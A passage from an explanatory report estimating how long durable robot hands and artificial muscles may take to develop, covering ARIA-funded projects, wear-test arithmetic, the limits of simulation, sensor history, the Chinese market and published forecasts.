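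| Pliantics | Voltage squeezes a rubbery film between stretchy electrodes | High voltages, reliability and manufacture |
| Elysium Robotics | Bundles of rubbery fibres change length with voltage | Full-sized muscles as strong and quick as human ones |
| Stellar Advanced Concepts | Air pressure works a stack of braided tubes | Precise movement at low speed and under changing loads |
| Wavedrives | Magnets pass on the force without touching | Shrinking the device without losing efficiency |
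| Createc | An electric drive imitates the force and power of muscle | High torque without a gearbox's drawbacks |

The rubbery film illustrates why such projects need a laboratory. The pressure that squeezes it is:

*p* = ε₀ε(*V*/*d*)²

Here *V* is the voltage, *d* is the film's thickness, ε₀ is a physical constant and ε describes the material. For a typical rubber with ε = 3, 3,000 volts across a film 0.05 millimetres thick gives about one atmosphere of pressure. A film a tenth as thick needs only 300 volts for the same pressure, but a muscle of the same size needs ten times as many layers, and a single pinhole can let a spark through. An AI could calculate the ideal thickness in a moment, but someone has to run the machine that makes the films to find out how many have holes.

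Two years after ARIA chose its teams, few measurable results have been published. On its *Robot Dexterity* page, ARIA credits the programme with "major developments" in actuators, artificial muscles and skins, but gives no figures for strength, lifetime or cost. It lists 25 of the 26 hardware projects as active and the other, the air-powered muscle, as closed, without giving a reason. Two of the active projects are robot hands led by the London company Shadow Robot (2025), which shares £11 million with its partners. Most of the projects may have years left to run, so the lack of published results is weak evidence of failure.

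ARIA has raised the budget to £94 million, from the £52 million that the University of Bristol reported in early 2025, and now wants complete systems that work in the field. It aims to appoint a partner in February 2027 to help turn the research into products for two years, with a possible two-year extension. On that schedule, the work from first grants to products would finish in 2029, or in 2031 with the extension.

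### Ten million grips

Ten million grips is a reasonable lifespan target for a robot hand in commercial use. At the roughly 9,000 grasps a day that Dong Qinpeng of Geek+ gave for a warehouse robot, that is about three years of work. A test rig making one grip a second without stopping would take 116 days to reach ten million.

The wear test takes the full 116 days only if the hand passes. A hand that lasts 500,000 grips, the top of Dong's range for the leading makers, breaks in under six days, and its designers can then start on the next version. If each redesign doubles the hand's life, five redesigns take it from 500,000 grips to more than ten million, and the six tests take 295 days in total. If each new version also takes two months to make, the whole process takes about 20 months. The doubling is a guess, and some designs will reach a dead end, but wear tests alone can't easily account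 for a delay of decades.

Testing in parallel lets engineers compare a hundred designs in the same 116 days. It does less to shorten the test of one design. A hundred identical hands make ten million grips between them in 28 hours, but no single hand has made more than 100,000. If hands broke purely by chance, that would be as informative as one hand making all ten million. With wear, however, the risk rises as the hand ages. Engineers often describe this with the Weibull formula:

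share of hands surviving *n* grips = exp(−(*n*/*L*)^*b*)

*L* is a typical lifetime, and *b* measures how steeply the risk of failure rises with age. *b* is 1 if hands fail purely by chance and higher if they wear out. The formula implies that *k* hands surviving *n* grips each are as good evidence as one hand surviving *n* × *k*^(1/*b*) grips. If *b* is 3, the hundred hands are as good evidence as one hand that survives 464,000 grips. Each of them would have to survive 2.15 million grips, which takes 25 days, to match one hand that survives ten million. Testing a hundred hands instead of one therefore shortens the test less than fivefold, and only if the engineers already know *b*.

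Harsher tests can save more time. Under the cube rule for ball bearings, doubling the load cuts the lifetime to an eighth, so the test would take about two weeks. This works if the heavier load wears out the same part in the same way, but not if it snaps a tendon that would normally fray. Running the test faster can also mislead, because it may overheat a motor that would cool between grips in a real job. Engineers can age rubber and glue faster by heating them, but heat doesn't reproduce the effects of grit, dishwater or a knock against a shelf.

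### What simulation can replace

ARIA lets a team design a hand and check it entirely in simulation, but then pairs the team with people who can build it. Several of the funded projects develop software for this kind of design. Simulation can also save physical work on sensors. In Read's example, a simulation might show that adding touch receptors to a patch of skin stops reducing errors beyond a certain density, so sensor makers needn't try to exceed that density.

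Engineers can already do much of the early design of a robot hand on a computer. They can choose the number and position of the joints, size the motors, estimate how hot they get and check that the parts don't collide. They can also train a controller on the simulated hand before building the real one. These steps rely on well-understood physics and on materials whose properties engineers have measured.

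Simulation is less reliable for friction, soft contact and new materials, and least reliable for wear. How fast a tendon frays depends on tiny flaws in its surface, the lubricant and any dirt that gets in. Manufactured hands also differ slightly from one another, so testing an ideal hand doesn't show how long the worst one in a thousand will last. An AI could learn to predict some of this from records of many broken hands. Engineers could then skip tests on designs that resemble old ones, but there would be no such records for a hand driven by a new kind of artificial muscle.

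Simulation may be able to supply training data for touch. Mu Yao, who teaches at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tried to build collections of real touch recordings with several institutions, found it heartbreaking, and turned to simulated force and touch data instead, according to DoNews's *机器人补上“最后一厘米”* (2026).

A new hand also needs new training. Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of a company that makes robot hands, told National Business Daily that nobody can collect the data to train a model for a hand until the hand exists. By his account, only tens of thousands of real recordings from dexterous hands are publicly available, compared with about a million from whole robots. Collecting the data would add to the delay, though probably not by much for many tasks, since GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each.

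### How long earlier sensors and hands took

The gel-based touch sensor, in which a camera films the inside of a soft pad, took about 12 years to go from the laboratory to the robot parts market. Micah Johnson and Edward Adelson presented the first version, GelSight, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2009. A company of the same name, founded in 2011, sold instruments for inspecting surfaces. In 2014, MIT researchers put a small version of the sensor on a robot gripper, which used it to plug in a USB cable. Ready-made robot fingertips of this kind went on sale in about 2021.

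Hands with several fingers took longer. American laboratories built capable ones in the early and mid-1980s, including the Utah/MIT hand, which had four fingers and 16 joints moved by tendons, and a few other laboratories obtained copies. Shadow Robot began selling its five-fingered hand about twenty years later, in the mid-2000s. Comparable hands have become much cheaper only recently, and they still wear out too fast for many factories.

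These dates probably make the problem look harder than it is, because for most of that time hardly anyone wanted to buy a robot hand. The Chinese research firm GGII, cited by National Business Daily, counted 19,200 dexterous hands sold in China in 2025, up 237% on the year before, which implies only about 5,700 in 2024. Makers selling so few hands could hardly pay for years of endurance testing or for production lines for special gears. GGII expects sales of 70,200 in 2026 and more than 430,000 in 2030.

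Robot hands have changed quickly since demand for them appeared. A price war in China has halved the cost of humanoid hands, though the cost of precision parts has been harder to reduce (Liao, 2026, *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*). Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) describes a tendon-driven hand that weighs 290 grams and grips with 500 newtons, about as hard as a man can. That weight presumably excludes the motors, which are separate from the hand. Another new hand has more than 300 touch points in its palm and camera sensors in its fingertips. Earlier in the year, Niu and colleagues had listed the lack of dense sensing in palms as a bottleneck.

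### The case for a short delay

If the missing parts need only ordinary engineering and larger production runs, the history of laboratory inventions is a poor guide to how long they will take. Some recent fixes have been of this ordinary kind. Inspire Robots, whose cheap hands broke after about 50 lifts at one customer, originally gave some models hard plastic shells because researchers rarely knocked them. It switched some models to metal when robot makers began to buy the hands, according to Yicai. The company is ten years old and shipped more than 10,000 hands last year. In the autumn it unveiled a hand with 22 degrees of freedom and no tendons, according to Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026).

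Yicai also describes how the Chinese company AgiBot prepared its G2 robot for a tablet computer factory. AgiBot started choosing some of the core parts in early 2025, and the robot entered the factory less than a year later, in December. One quality engineer spent more than three months at a supplier. Once the robot was in the factory, AgiBot found and fixed dozens of problems with hardware, software and communications. None of this work required a discovery.

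Companies are also trying many designs at once. Gasgoo counted more than 20 exhibitors with dexterous hands at a Shanghai fair in July. Some hands had motors in the joints, some used tendons, and others combined tendons, links and motors. If each of 20 designs had an independent 5% chance of solving the durability problem, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). But the chances aren't independent, because many hands depend on similar small motors, gears and cables, and a weakness in one of those parts could make most of the designs fail.

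Money for developing robot hands is no longer scarce. GGII counted about 12.8 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) of investment in Chinese hand companies between 2023 and May 2026, more than ten times ARIA's budget. DoNews reports that the touch-sensor maker Tashan delivers tens of thousands of sensors a month, but that demand is growing faster than the technology. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, states that "the bottlenecks look breakable", citing better hands among other things.

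Most of the progress in robot hands has been in specifications such as joints, force and weight, which don't measure how long a hand lasts. Heavy investment is a good reason to expect faster testing and cheaper parts, but a weaker reason to expect a gearless artificial muscle, or a skin as durable as human skin, by any particular date.

### Estimates of the delay

The published estimates start their clocks at different moments and measure different things:

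| Who | Delay | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | None for a large amount of profitable work | People can already steer existing robots |
| Elon Musk | About a year from October 2026, for Optimus's hands and durability | Tesla's development plans |
| Yang Ping, chief executive of Zhang's company | Six months to two years for one or two factory processes, and three to five years for wide use | Working robots will collect the data that improves them |
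| Read | Five years for a transformative change in robot manipulation | The programme's own target |
| Dynomight | "Substantial", with no figure | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| Timothy B. Lee | 10 to 20 years from a perfect prototype to 100 million or more cheap robots | The slow spread of earlier machines |

Musk and Yang sell robots or parts, so they have reason to be optimistic, while ARIA has to choose a goal ambitious enough to justify its funding. Lee's estimate is mostly about manufacturing, so it could be right even if a perfect hand were designed tomorrow. Dynomight is the only person in the table who asks how fast superintelligent AI could develop the missing hardware, but gives no number.

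A delay of one to five years seems reasonable for a hand that uses known materials and only has to last longer. The 20-month example, Musk's estimate and Yang's three to five years for wide use all fall within that range. AI could shorten the design work and run many tests at once, but it would still have to wait for the final design to finish its durability test. The time needed for a new kind of muscle or skin is much harder to estimate. Even the gel sensor, which was useful from the start and combined existing parts, took more than a decade with few buyers. AI and a large market might have cut that to a few years, but an invention that doesn't work yet could take far longer.
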